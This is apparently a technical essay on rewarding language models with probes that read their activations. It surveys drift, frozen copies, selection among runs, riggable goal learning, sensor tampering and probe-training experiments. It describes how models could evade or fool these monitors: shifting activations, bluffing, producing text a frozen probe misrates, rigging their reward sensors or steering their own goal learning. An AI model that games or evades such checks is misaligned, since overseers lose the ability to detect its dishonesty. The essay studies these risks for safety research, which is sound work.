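Detaching the reward might also make any evasion that occurs more general. In a discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one participant guesses that a gradient through a probe would mostly break that one probe, while a model trained by reward might learn to think in ways that set off no probe. This is plausible, since a change in what the model thinks about affects every reading of it, but the participant offers no experiment. Another comment points out that a reward model, the network that scores answers in ordinary training from human preferences, is basically a probe if a linear layer computes its score from its final activations. This is some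 reassurance that training on a probe is not unusual. However, a reward model usually reads the text with its own weights, so it is a precedent for the frozen copy rather than for the detached reward.

### Drift without any pressure on the probe

The behavior term can't train the model to rotate its activations to change the probe's readings, but it does change weights that produce the activations, so the readings can change as a side effect.

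Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, observed this in training that used no probe. Their model had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof, so in some runs the model ended up bluffing on statements that did not follow. Bottman and Oblomkov then took a probe they had fitted before training and applied it to ten of these models. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable statements as derivable, in agreement with the bluffs. But given a random pair of one derivable and one underivable statement, it still scored the derivable one higher 92 to 99 percent of the time. The models therefore still held the information, and the probe's readings for many underivable statements had moved past the cutoff.

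Drift of this kind would harm some detached rewards more than others. The behavior term compares outputs with one another, and adding the same constant to every reward does not change the term's expected value. If drift lowers the readings of honest and dishonest answers equally, a penalty proportional to the reading works as before, but a penalty that applies only above a cutoff could stop working entirely.

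Other experiments suggest that drift is common and uneven. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in a network's activations. About 28 percent of the active features turned over during a run of reinforcement learning. The largest change in any one feature was more than four times as great at layer 27 as at layer 6. A probe on an early layer may therefore stay accurate longer, if that layer contains what the designers want to measure.

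In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) fitted to pairs of activations restored it in all nine cases without new labels. Designers could use this method during training to recalibrate the probe behind a detached reward. This would correct the probe's readings but would not ensure that the network still represents what the designers care about.

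### Selection among runs

The average reward still rises when the reading falls, but a detached update leaves this out, so it is not the gradient of J. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that an incentive is present if some behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though it were not present. A change in the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive. By these definitions, a detached reward hides the incentive to change the activations, while a frozen copy removes it.

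Krueger and colleagues studied learners that could make their own future task easier. In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperated averaged 0 per round, and one that always defected averaged −0.5. They wanted the agent to care only about the current round, so they trained it only on that round's reward, and it learned to defect as intended.

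The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate improved its own later rounds, so it scored higher at the next comparison and was more likely to be copied. The outer procedure therefore exposed an incentive to cooperate that had no visible effect under the inner procedure alone.

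This happened even when the comparison took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation correlates with high current rewards. In another test, without a population, the same correlation misled Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although it too was supposed to consider only the current reward.

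The same thing could happen to a detached probe reward. Suppose designers train 20 models and keep the one with the highest average reward. In the toy case, a fully honest model earns 0.6. If drift in another run has lowered the reading for dishonest answers to 0.3, a model that gives only such answers earns 0.76, so the designers keep it. Choosing by J brings back the pressure that the update left out, even though no gradient passed through the probe. Langlois and Everitt's point about evolution strategies has the same basis, since these also compare whole policies by total reward. Labs routinely compare runs and settings, so designers would need to choose with a score that excludes the probe.

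Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It reduced the unwanted cooperation to near its original level in most settings but failed in a simulated news recommender. It would not help with a probe either, because a model's activations move with it to the next environment.

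Krueger and colleagues treat the choice of learning algorithm as part of specifying the task. The performance measure describes what the designers want, and the algorithm partly determines which ways of achieving it the learner will find. This is the fourth view's main claim and also its weak point, because a safeguard that depends on the algorithm can disappear when someone improves the algorithm.

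### What a frozen copy can't report

A frozen copy avoids both drift and the selection of favorable activations, but the learner can still learn to produce text that the copy misjudges. Prasad and colleagues used this design to make evasion harder, and concluded that in their case learning the task was easier for the model than fooling the probe. They add that more optimization might change this. When Fel and colleagues trained for much longer against a frozen copy, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the probe rated as harmless.

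The copy's activations also reflect how the old network represents the text, which may differ from how the new one represents it. Suppose the learner learns during training that a drug is dangerous, and then tells a user that it is safe. The copy never learned about the danger, so its activations may contain no sign of a falsehood. Conversely, if the learner truthfully corrects an error that the copy still represents as true, the probe marks the correction as false.

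Some properties of a model do not appear in the text. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a model expresses from what it relies on. An outside reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but only the screening model's computation shows whether the score depends on gender. A frozen copy can penalize text about gender, but it cannot detect whether the new network uses gender to decide.

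Designers could replace the copy with a newer version from time to time. Each replacement would bring in any changes in the learner's activations, so the design would behave like a detached reward with a delay. A more current reading exposes the score to more drift and selection.

### Reward as reinforcement

The argument so far has treated the learner as something an algorithm adjusts. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defends this view of reinforcement learning in general. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this does not by itself produce an agent that wants reward.

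Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. It has no particular reason to do so, because its training strengthened thoughts about trash, not about the button. It could predict that pressing the button would make it press more in future, but its present motives don't make that attractive. This resembles current-reward optimization, except that the agent judges the future by the motives training gave it, which need not match any reward function.

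Applied to a probe, the argument means that a model trained on R(x, h) would not automatically aim for low readings. It would do so only if it had already thought about the reading and then received high rewards. Ring and Orseau's agents are different because they are maximizers by definition and are able to find the maximum.

Cohen's example of an agent that plays a series of new games describes training that does reinforce thoughts about reward. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest another reply, that selection can favor learners that behave as if they planned for future reward, whether or not any of them represents it. Turner's argument concerns the agent's motives, but a designer may be just as badly off if the readings fall when the agent has no motive to lower them.

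A model could also seek high scores as a means to another goal. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* makes this point about ordinary training on outputs, where a capable enough agent would discover that scoring well helps it achieve almost any goal it has. Such an agent doesn't have to value reward itself, so Turner's argument does not rule it out. The post concedes that its own case for probe rewards probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to defeat the probe.

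The post argues that this would be hard for anything weaker. If someone scanned your brain and trained a classifier that caught 99.9 percent of your lies, including those you barely noticed yourself, it isn't obvious how you would start to defeat it. One commenter answers that you could try out different thoughts and turn toward those that the classifier reacted to least. The post's author replies that a person might feel the reaction while thinking, but a language model in standard training does not, because the algorithm computes the reward after the model has finished its answer. That rules out trial and error within a single answer, but not across many answers, which is how reinforcement learning works.

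### Beliefs that reward never trains

Detaching the reward removes one term of the gradient, but the behavior term still updates every weight, including those that produce the activations the probe reads. Byrnes's proposal in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* would prevent that as well, by letting the reward depend on beliefs but never train them.

Byrnes takes the idea from human compassion. People feel better when they believe that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside a learned model of the world, as a probe reward does. Yet people can generally still tell when a friend is suffering, although knowing it is unpleasant. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places, and trains beliefs with prediction errors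 and desires with reward.

In a simple version of this picture, the belief system has weights φ and turns the agent's history into a vector b_φ. The desire system has weights w and scores each thought or plan as w·b_φ, with a positive score for a good plan. The updates are then

- φ changes only to make better predictions,
- w changes only to make the scores match the reward R(b_φ).

If the agent considers a plan that involves lying, and a probe on b_φ lowers the reward, w learns to give such plans a low score. Nothing adjusts φ to make the lie look like something else. Such a change would also usually make predictions worse, so the belief system's own training would tend to undo it.

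Byrnes first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the probe. In a footnote dated February 13, 2026, he called this oversimplified, because if a plan for undetected deception came up by chance, w would still learn to prefer it. The separation removes the gradient's pressure on representations but leaves some of its pressure on behavior, including pressure toward misconduct that the probe misses.

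The desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, because they determine what the agent attends to and where it goes, and so which experiences train its beliefs. A person who finds news of suffering painful may learn to avoid it, and then knows less about it without having altered any belief. Byrnes accepts that evasion of this general kind is common in people. Their understanding of others can remain accurate while its connection to their feelings weakens. He considers the approach worth researching but says it may not work at all.

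Current language models have no such division. The same weights hold what the model has learned about the world and how it tends to act on that knowledge, so Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz's rule for these models. One commenter suggests applying the reward only to weights responsible for desires, using gradient routing, a technique that sends chosen training signals only to chosen weights. The commenter says it is unclear whether such weights exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

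*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks the designs from least to most promising: differentiating through the probe, detaching the reward, reading a frozen copy, and separating beliefs from desires. This ranking mostly fits how the gradient acts in each design. A frozen copy protects the reading but doesn't show what the learner now believes. Byrnes's design would keep access to current beliefs, but those beliefs would continue to change as the agent learned, and a probe fitted to the old encoding could misread the new one even though the reward had not influenced it.

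## Can an agent gain by steering its own beliefs?

Byrnes's design would keep reward from training an agent's beliefs. That protection matters only if the agent could otherwise gain by changing them, and the four views disagree about whether it could. The answer depends on how the agent can change its beliefs. An agent that can only gather evidence can gain much less than one that can adopt any belief it chooses.

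### An agent that must follow the evidence

Suppose an agent is 60 percent confident that a claim is true. It can run a test that comes out positive 75 percent of the time if the claim is true and 12.5 percent of the time if it is false. The agent expects a positive result with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, a positive result raises its confidence to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and a negative one lowers it to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. Since the two results are equally likely, the agent's expected confidence after the test is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6, the same as before the test.

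This is true of every test. For a claim H and possible observations o,

Σ_o P(o)·P(H | o) = Σ_o P(H, o) = P(H).

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect any investigation to raise its confidence in a hypothesis H on average. Taping a photograph over the camera doesn't help, for the same reason as in Hibbard's example. The result holds only if the agent's actions can't change whether H is true. An agent can raise its confidence that a room is warm by turning on the heating, because doing so warms the room.

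The agent can still choose how far its confidence will spread around the average, and under some reward functions this choice can increase its reward. The usual model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its reward depends on the state of the world and the action, so the expected reward is an average over states weighted by the agent's belief, which makes it linear in that belief. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues allowed the reward to be any function of the belief. One of their reasons was that an agent can locate a hidden object without ever seeing it, by searching every other place, so no state or action marks the moment of success. They acknowledged the objection that information is only ever a means to something else, but answered that designers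 sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance.

The test above affects three such rewards differently:

| Reward at confidence p | Shape | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Straight line | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| max(p, 1 − p) | Convex (curves upward) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
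| 4p(1 − p) | Concave (curves downward) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

With the linear reward, the agent has no reason to run the test or to avoid it. The second reward is higher when the agent is sure either way, so the agent would give up up to 0.2 to run the test. (Hibbard's agent, which bets on a hidden variable, has exactly this expected utility.) The third reward is higher when the agent is unsure, so the agent would give up as much as 0.36 to avoid the test. All three agents update correctly, but the curvature of the reward determines whether they seek information or avoid it.

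The amount of curvature also matters. The graph of max(p, 1 − p) is two straight lines that meet at 0.5, so a test that could move the agent from 0.9 only to 0.95 or 0.85 doesn't raise its expected reward. Araya-López and colleagues also consider a reward based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. This reward curves everywhere, so every informative test raises its expected value. In the example, it rises from 0.03 to 0.32 bits on average. They prove that if the reward is convex in the belief, so is the total reward the agent can expect under its best policy. Free evidence therefore never lowers this total, however far ahead the agent plans. This supports the view that rewarding beliefs prevents self-deception, at least for Bayesian agents with convex rewards.

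Designers sometimes want to keep uncertainty high rather than reduce it. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) describes control systems that do this to protect privacy. Rewards for uncertainty are mostly concave, so methods that rely on convexity don't work for them. Molloy instead assumes a limit on how steeply the reward changes with the belief, and proves that there is then also a limit on how steeply the value of the best policy changes.

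Some rewards are neither convex nor concave in the agent's beliefs. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) gives the example of a museum monitor that earns 1 whenever it assigns a probability above a set threshold to any one location for a visitor. A threshold can make an agent prefer worse evidence. Suppose an agent starts with 0.6 confidence in a particular claim and earns 1 if its confidence ends at 0.9 or higher.

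| Test | Possible results | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The test above | 0.9 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.50 |
| A perfect test | 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.60 |
| A test with some false positives | 0.9 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 | 0.67 |

The last test always comes out positive if the claim is true, and does so one time in six if it is false. The agent prefers it to the perfect test because it raises the agent's confidence to the required 0.9 more often. No series of tests can do better, because the agent's average confidence across all outcomes must stay at 0.6. If its confidence reaches 0.9 with probability x, that average is at least 0.9x, so x can be at most two thirds. Once the agent reaches 0.9, it has reason to refuse any further test that might lower its confidence. Its evidence always supports its beliefs, but the perfect test would have been more useful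 to a designer who wanted to know whether the claim was true.

### An agent that is learning its own goal

Beliefs about goals raise a further problem, because the agent uses them to judge its own success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximize it. In the paper's example, a child must choose between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and learns which goal is right by asking a parent. The first answer is final, and before hearing it the child gives each goal a probability of one half.

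They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the environment and the agent can only find out what it is. For a reward function R, a history h and possible environments μ, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent has ordinary Bayesian beliefs about a fixed fact, so it can't change them on average. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable. In a riggable process, the agent can push the average toward the goal it finds easier to achieve.

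| What the child expects the parents to say | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The same career, but it doesn't know which | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor, each as likely as the other and independently for each parent | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Both will say "doctor" | Riggable |

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid world. The agent receives 10 for reaching some money under the banker's goal, or 1 for reaching a stethoscope under the doctor's goal, and loses 0.1 for every move. The money is one move away, and asking the father adds two moves.

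In the riggable case, the child knows that either parent would say "doctor". If it asks the father and then fetches the stethoscope, it gets 0.7. If it never asks, its goal stays half banker and half doctor, so going straight for the money has a nominal value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The trained agent went for the money, although the correct reward function valued this at −0.1. A Bayesian agent that knew the answer in advance would already believe it. The child can predict the answer with certainty, but its beliefs about its goal don't reflect that answer until it asks, so it gains nominal value by not asking.

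In the uninfluenceable case, the same agent has an incentive to ask. Without an answer, it can again expect 4.9. If it asks the father first, it gets 9.7 half of the time and 0.7 the other half, for an average of 5.2. This follows from the curvature argument, because the value of the best action is the larger of two straight lines, one for the money and one for the stethoscope, and so is convex in the belief about the goal.

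An agent can manipulate a process that is unriggable but influenceable without changing the average. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and also gives it the goal of making that color win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals without changing which side it will play. The goal is still a white victory with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent's goal is always for its opponent to win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

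Riggable processes permit worse behavior. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both goals. The child still asks the mother, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and would get only 1 as a doctor. Asking the father would have scored one point more by either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made to fail this way by relabeling its reward functions. The best policy for the relabeled process is certain to do worse than another policy by every one of its reward functions.

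Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy, such as what the mother would have said if the child had gone straight to her. Asking the father instead doesn't change what the mother would have said. If the child can already predict her answer, it doesn't need to visit her. In the grid world, when the mother was sure to say "banker", an agent with this goal went straight for the money and got 9.9. The original agent got 9.5 because it first had to collect an answer it already knew.

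This remedy requires designers to define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting an agent's goal therefore can't simply demand unriggable learning.

### Excluding actions that bias the evidence

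Everitt and Hutter instead restrict the agent's actions. Their agent learns its utility function from the rewards it observes. In their chess example, it assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a lost game at −1, and probability 1/3 to one that values it at 1. Both give a neutral position a value of 0. The agent can also rig its sensors to report a reward of 1.

Without any restriction, the agent loses the game and rigs its sensors to report a reward of 1. Only the second function gives a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent treats the rigged reward as evidence about its goal, becomes certain that losing was the goal all along, and counts the result as worth 1.

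The restriction compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, taking any rigged sensors into account. C(r | s) is the combined probability of all the utility functions that give s the value r. An action is consistency-preserving if the two are equal,

B(r | s) = C(r | s),

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. If the agent loses with rigged sensors, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. The action fails the test, and the agent may not take it.

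When an action passes, replacing B with C makes the expected later belief in each utility function u equal to the present one:

Σ_r B(r | s)·C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s)·C(u | s, r) = C(u).

This is the averaging property that Bayes' rule gives for fixed facts, imposed here as a limit on the agent's actions. The agent can still learn from the reward it sees, but it can't choose an action because of what it expects the evidence to show. Losing honestly is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and a neutral position is worth 0, so the agent tries not to lose. It also has no reason to resist learning, because it values actions by what it will later believe about its goal.

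The designers don't have to list the actions that count as rigging or find the state of the sensors in the agent's representation of the world. In a small simulation, an agent chose among 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: intact, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward, or stuck at the highest. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state with sensors stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the restriction left only states with intact sensors.

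Everitt and Hutter proved their theorem only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The theorem also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensors are intact. Designers could arrange this by calibrating C on states they know to be free of tampering, and two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation. Some harmless delusions pass the test, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0.

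One of their open questions is whether the condition could hold on average over states instead of in each state. The example of the chess player that swaps its goals is a reason for caution, because the swap also leaves the average unchanged.

### Beliefs chosen for their benefits

Bayes' rule has so far limited what the agent can gain. Without it, an agent could collect the full reward under max(p, 1 − p) just by becoming certain, as Hibbard's agent could if it were able to write its own beliefs.

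Real agents also have to act on their beliefs, and false beliefs lead to worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) study this trade-off in *Optimal Expectations*, an economics paper. They assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so someone who overestimates the chance of success is happier in the meantime but makes worse decisions. Under this assumption, the beliefs that give the highest average well-being over a lifetime are generally too optimistic. When the bias is small, the gain from anticipation is roughly proportional to the bias, while the loss from worse decisions is roughly proportional to its square and therefore smaller.

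A toy version makes this concrete. An event has a true chance of p = 0.4. The agent chooses a stake x, receives x if the event happens, and pays x²/2 in any case. If it believes that the chance is q, it expects qx − x²/2, which is highest when x = q. It therefore bets more when it is more optimistic. Its real expected payoff is pq − q²/2, while the payoff it looks forward to is q² − q²/2 = q²/2. Suppose real payoffs count in full and anticipated ones have a weight of 0.2:

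| Believed chance q | Real payoff | Anticipated payoff | Real payoff + 0.2 × anticipated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08000 | 0.08000 | 0.09600 |
| 0.41 | 0.07995 | 0.08405 | 0.09676 |
| 0.50 | 0.07500 | 0.12500 | 0.10000 |
| 0.60 | 0.06000 | 0.18000 | 0.09600 |
| 1.00 | −0.10000 | 0.50000 | 0.00000 |

When q goes from 0.40 to 0.41, the agent loses 0.00005 in real payoff and gains 0.00081 in weighted anticipation, about 16 times as much. The loss then grows faster than the gain. With a weight of w on anticipation, the total is highest where p − q + wq = 0, so the best belief is

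q = p/(1 − w) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The accurate belief is best only if w is 0. As w rises, the best belief moves further from the truth, and at w = 0.6 it reaches certainty. Brunnermeier and Parker weight anticipated and real payoffs equally, which would also lead to certainty in this toy case. In their investment model, the risk of ruin prevents such extreme beliefs. They also don't let people believe in impossible outcomes, such as winning a lottery without a ticket.

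The bias favors whatever outcome the agent has bet on, even if most people wouldn't call that outcome good. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's market examples, an asset has a 75 percent chance of a good return. At the equilibrium price, 78 percent of investors believe the chance is 82 percent and buy the asset. The other 22 percent believe it is 38 percent and bet against it. Both groups overestimate their chances and look forward to winning.

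The loss from false beliefs restrains an agent only if that loss counts heavily enough. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* considers an agent that faces a random shock averaging zero and whose optimal effort is b/2. If the agent could believe whatever made it happiest, it would believe that the shock will equal b, so effort would seem unnecessary and it would make none. On average, it would end up worse off than it expected.

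Brunnermeier and Parker treat the choice of beliefs as hard-wired and unconscious, so the people in their model don't decide to be optimistic and don't know that they are biased. A training algorithm could set a language model's beliefs in the same way. A reward that adds the model's confidence to its task score has the same form as the toy case, with w as the weight on confidence. The confidence rewards that Jin and colleagues tested have no term for the real payoff, so nothing in them offsets the gain from certainty.

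Bayesian updating doesn't rule out this kind of bias, because the bias can be in the agent's starting belief. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents, for example, can start out optimistic and then update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent in the toy case starts with a belief of 0.5 and runs the test from the beginning of this section on claims of which 40 percent are true. It expects its belief after the test to average 0.5. But positive results are rarer than it expects, so its belief falls to 0.46 on average. Evidence therefore gradually removes the bias unless something restores it. Brunnermeier and Parker mention a variant in which beliefs reset every period to whatever is best at that point.

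An agent that planned with its current predictive model, as in Everitt and colleagues' Claims 8 and 9, would not gain from optimism. It would calculate the anticipated payoff as 0.4q − q²/2, using its current belief of 0.4. Both terms would then be highest at q = 0.4, whatever their weights.

### Rewards for changes in an internal state

A reward can also depend on how an internal state changes, instead of on its level. Hunger is the classic example. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a drive D as the distance between the body's condition, such as its temperature or glucose level, and an ideal setpoint. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

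r = D(now) − D(next).

If future rewards are discounted, an animal with this reward loses by making itself hungry in order to enjoy eating. Suppose it raises its drive from 2 to 5 and then brings it back to 2. The first step earns −3 and the second earns 3. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the total is −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3. If the animal instead ate ten steps after the first loss, the total would be about −1.95. Without discounting, the gain and loss would cancel, and the animal could let itself starve for a while without reducing its total reward.

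Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result by adding up the rewards along any path that ends at the setpoint. If D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount, then

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (total discounted drive).

Since D₀ is fixed, the animal gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible over time, provided γ is less than 1.

Raising a drive can still be worthwhile if it prevents a larger deviation later. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a cue and then ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to start warming themselves at the cue. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal.

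A similar idea in reinforcement learning, called potential-based shaping, lets designers give a learner hints without changing what it ought to do. Careless hints can cause cycles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes designers who rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

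Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the reward

F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

When the agent adds up these rewards with discounting, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that, so the best policies are the same with the hints as without them.

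If the potential is minus the drive, this reward becomes D(now) − γ·D(next), which differs from Keramati and Gutkin's only by the discount on the second term. That small difference changes the incentive:

| Path over two steps, with γ = 0.9 | Drive-reduction reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Rise to 5, then return to 2 | −0.30 | 0.38 |

The detour does not change the agent's return under the potential-based reward. The drive-reduction reward equals the potential-based one minus (1 − γ)·D(next), a small penalty for whatever drive remains after each step. This penalty gives the animal a reason to keep its drive low. A designer who wants the agent to care about an internal state would need the drive-reduction form, and one who wants to use the state only as a hint would need the potential-based form.

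Eck, Soh and colleagues applied potential-based shaping to belief states to help agents that can plan only a few steps ahead. Over a short horizon, the potential of the last belief state doesn't cancel, so it steers the agent toward beliefs from which the agent can expect more reward later.

The cancellation also requires the starting potential to be the same under every policy. This holds if the potential depends on a state of the world or on a belief that a fixed rule computes from the history. It can fail if the potential comes from the activations of the network being trained, because changing the network's weights can change its activations even at the start. Training can then influence the starting potential, and the hint can create an incentive of its own.

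Neither form protects the sensor that reads the internal state. Suppose an agent with a drive of 5 could set the reading to 0 without eating. Under the drive-reduction formula, it would earn 5, the same as for a meal that brought the real drive to 0. If changing the reading took less effort than finding food, the agent would do better by changing the reading. The loss of 0.3 discourages the agent from repeatedly raising and lowering the reading, but not from making a single false reduction that lasts.

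An error in estimating the effect of an action can be worse, because the agent can exploit it repeatedly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use the taste and smell of food to estimate how it will affect their bodies before they digest it. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. The artificial sweetener saccharin has the opposite effect, because it tastes as if it contains calories but has none.

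Suppose a sweetener tastes as if it would reduce a drive of 5 to 2. Each portion earns 3, but the real drive stays at 5. The next portion starts from 5 instead of the estimated 2, so it earns 3 again and the rewards no longer cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating sweetener forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while real food could earn at most 5 by removing the hunger.

Keramati and Gutkin use a related error to explain overeating. In their simulation, very tasty food earned a fixed bonus T on top of its drive reduction, and the agent kept eating past its setpoint. If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and each portion adds K to the internal state, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), or as a sensor that reads the internal state too low by that amount. The agent therefore eats as if it were hungrier than it is. Their stability theorem holds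 only if the agent's estimate of what food will do is unbiased, and the reward does not keep that estimate unbiased.

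## Does training change the behavior or the representation?

Training can change a learner's internal states even if the learner never plans to change them, so a drop in a probe's dishonesty reading does not by itself show that a model has become more honest. Three measurements help show what changed. An independent grader scores the behavior. Running the original probe on the trained model shows whether the old encoding still holds. Fitting a new probe to the trained model shows whether the information is still present in a simple form. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher reading than a randomly chosen good one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

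If the behavior improves and the original probe still works, training changed the behavior. If the behavior is as bad as before and only the new probe detects it, the encoding has moved. Running the original probe on the original network, with the new text as input, also helps. If the reading is still wrong, the text is the cause, not a change in the activations.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

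Prasad and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-3-12B produced the most favorable result for probe rewards. One probe located the individual claims in the model's answers, and another flagged factual errors among them. In a separate exchange, the model had to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes graded the withdrawals and corrections. The reward was this grade multiplied by legibility and relevance scores from the original Gemma. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, so no gradient passed through them.

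After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only a small part of this came from a change in how the model writes:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals repair individual claims | 13 |

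Much of the result in the second row comes from the setup of probes and inserted corrections. In a post about the work, Prasad and colleagues report that the untrained model got 24.9 points from inserted corrections when the same probes prompted it to check its claims. The 58 percent also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose among them.

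The 10-point improvement in the first row is the direct evidence that behavior changed. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, the language model Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time, so the style had not become noticeably worse. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, except for a two-point drop on one. The reward depended only on withdrawals and corrections, so the improvement in ordinary answers was a side effect.

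The probes also kept working after training. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among candidate corrections, and the success rates were essentially the same whether the activations came from the frozen copy or the trained model. On the trained model, 85 to 88 percent of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, although the probes flagged only 56 to 61 percent of all false claims.

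Prasad and colleagues conclude in their post that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because training with a frozen copy never put the two options in competition. It does show that 360 steps of training on text left the encoding intact. That was not guaranteed, since probes in other experiments lost accuracy through ordinary drift.

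The comparison of activation sources used a single run. Gemini supplied both the probe labels and the final grades, so a consistent mistake by Gemini would count as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

Such a reward can save money. Computing it for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas having Gemini check every correction with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. The activations also contained information that Gemma could not express in writing. When the researchers chose among 256 candidate corrections, using the probes worked nearly 15 percentage points better than using Gemma's written grades.

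### Toxicity, with and without a gradient

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two ways of training Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no prior alignment training, against a probe. Their probes were linear classifiers on the activations of one layer, each fitted to 500 of the model's replies to toxic comments.

In their first method, Wehner and Fritz had the untrained model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used the probe to select the least and most toxic replies to each comment. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the probability of the least toxic reply relative to the most toxic one, without passing gradients through the probe. Because the probe scored every reply before training began, this design is in effect the same as applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model. For comparison, they also trained a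 model on pairs chosen by a text classifier.

| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies to 100 test prompts | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of probes fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
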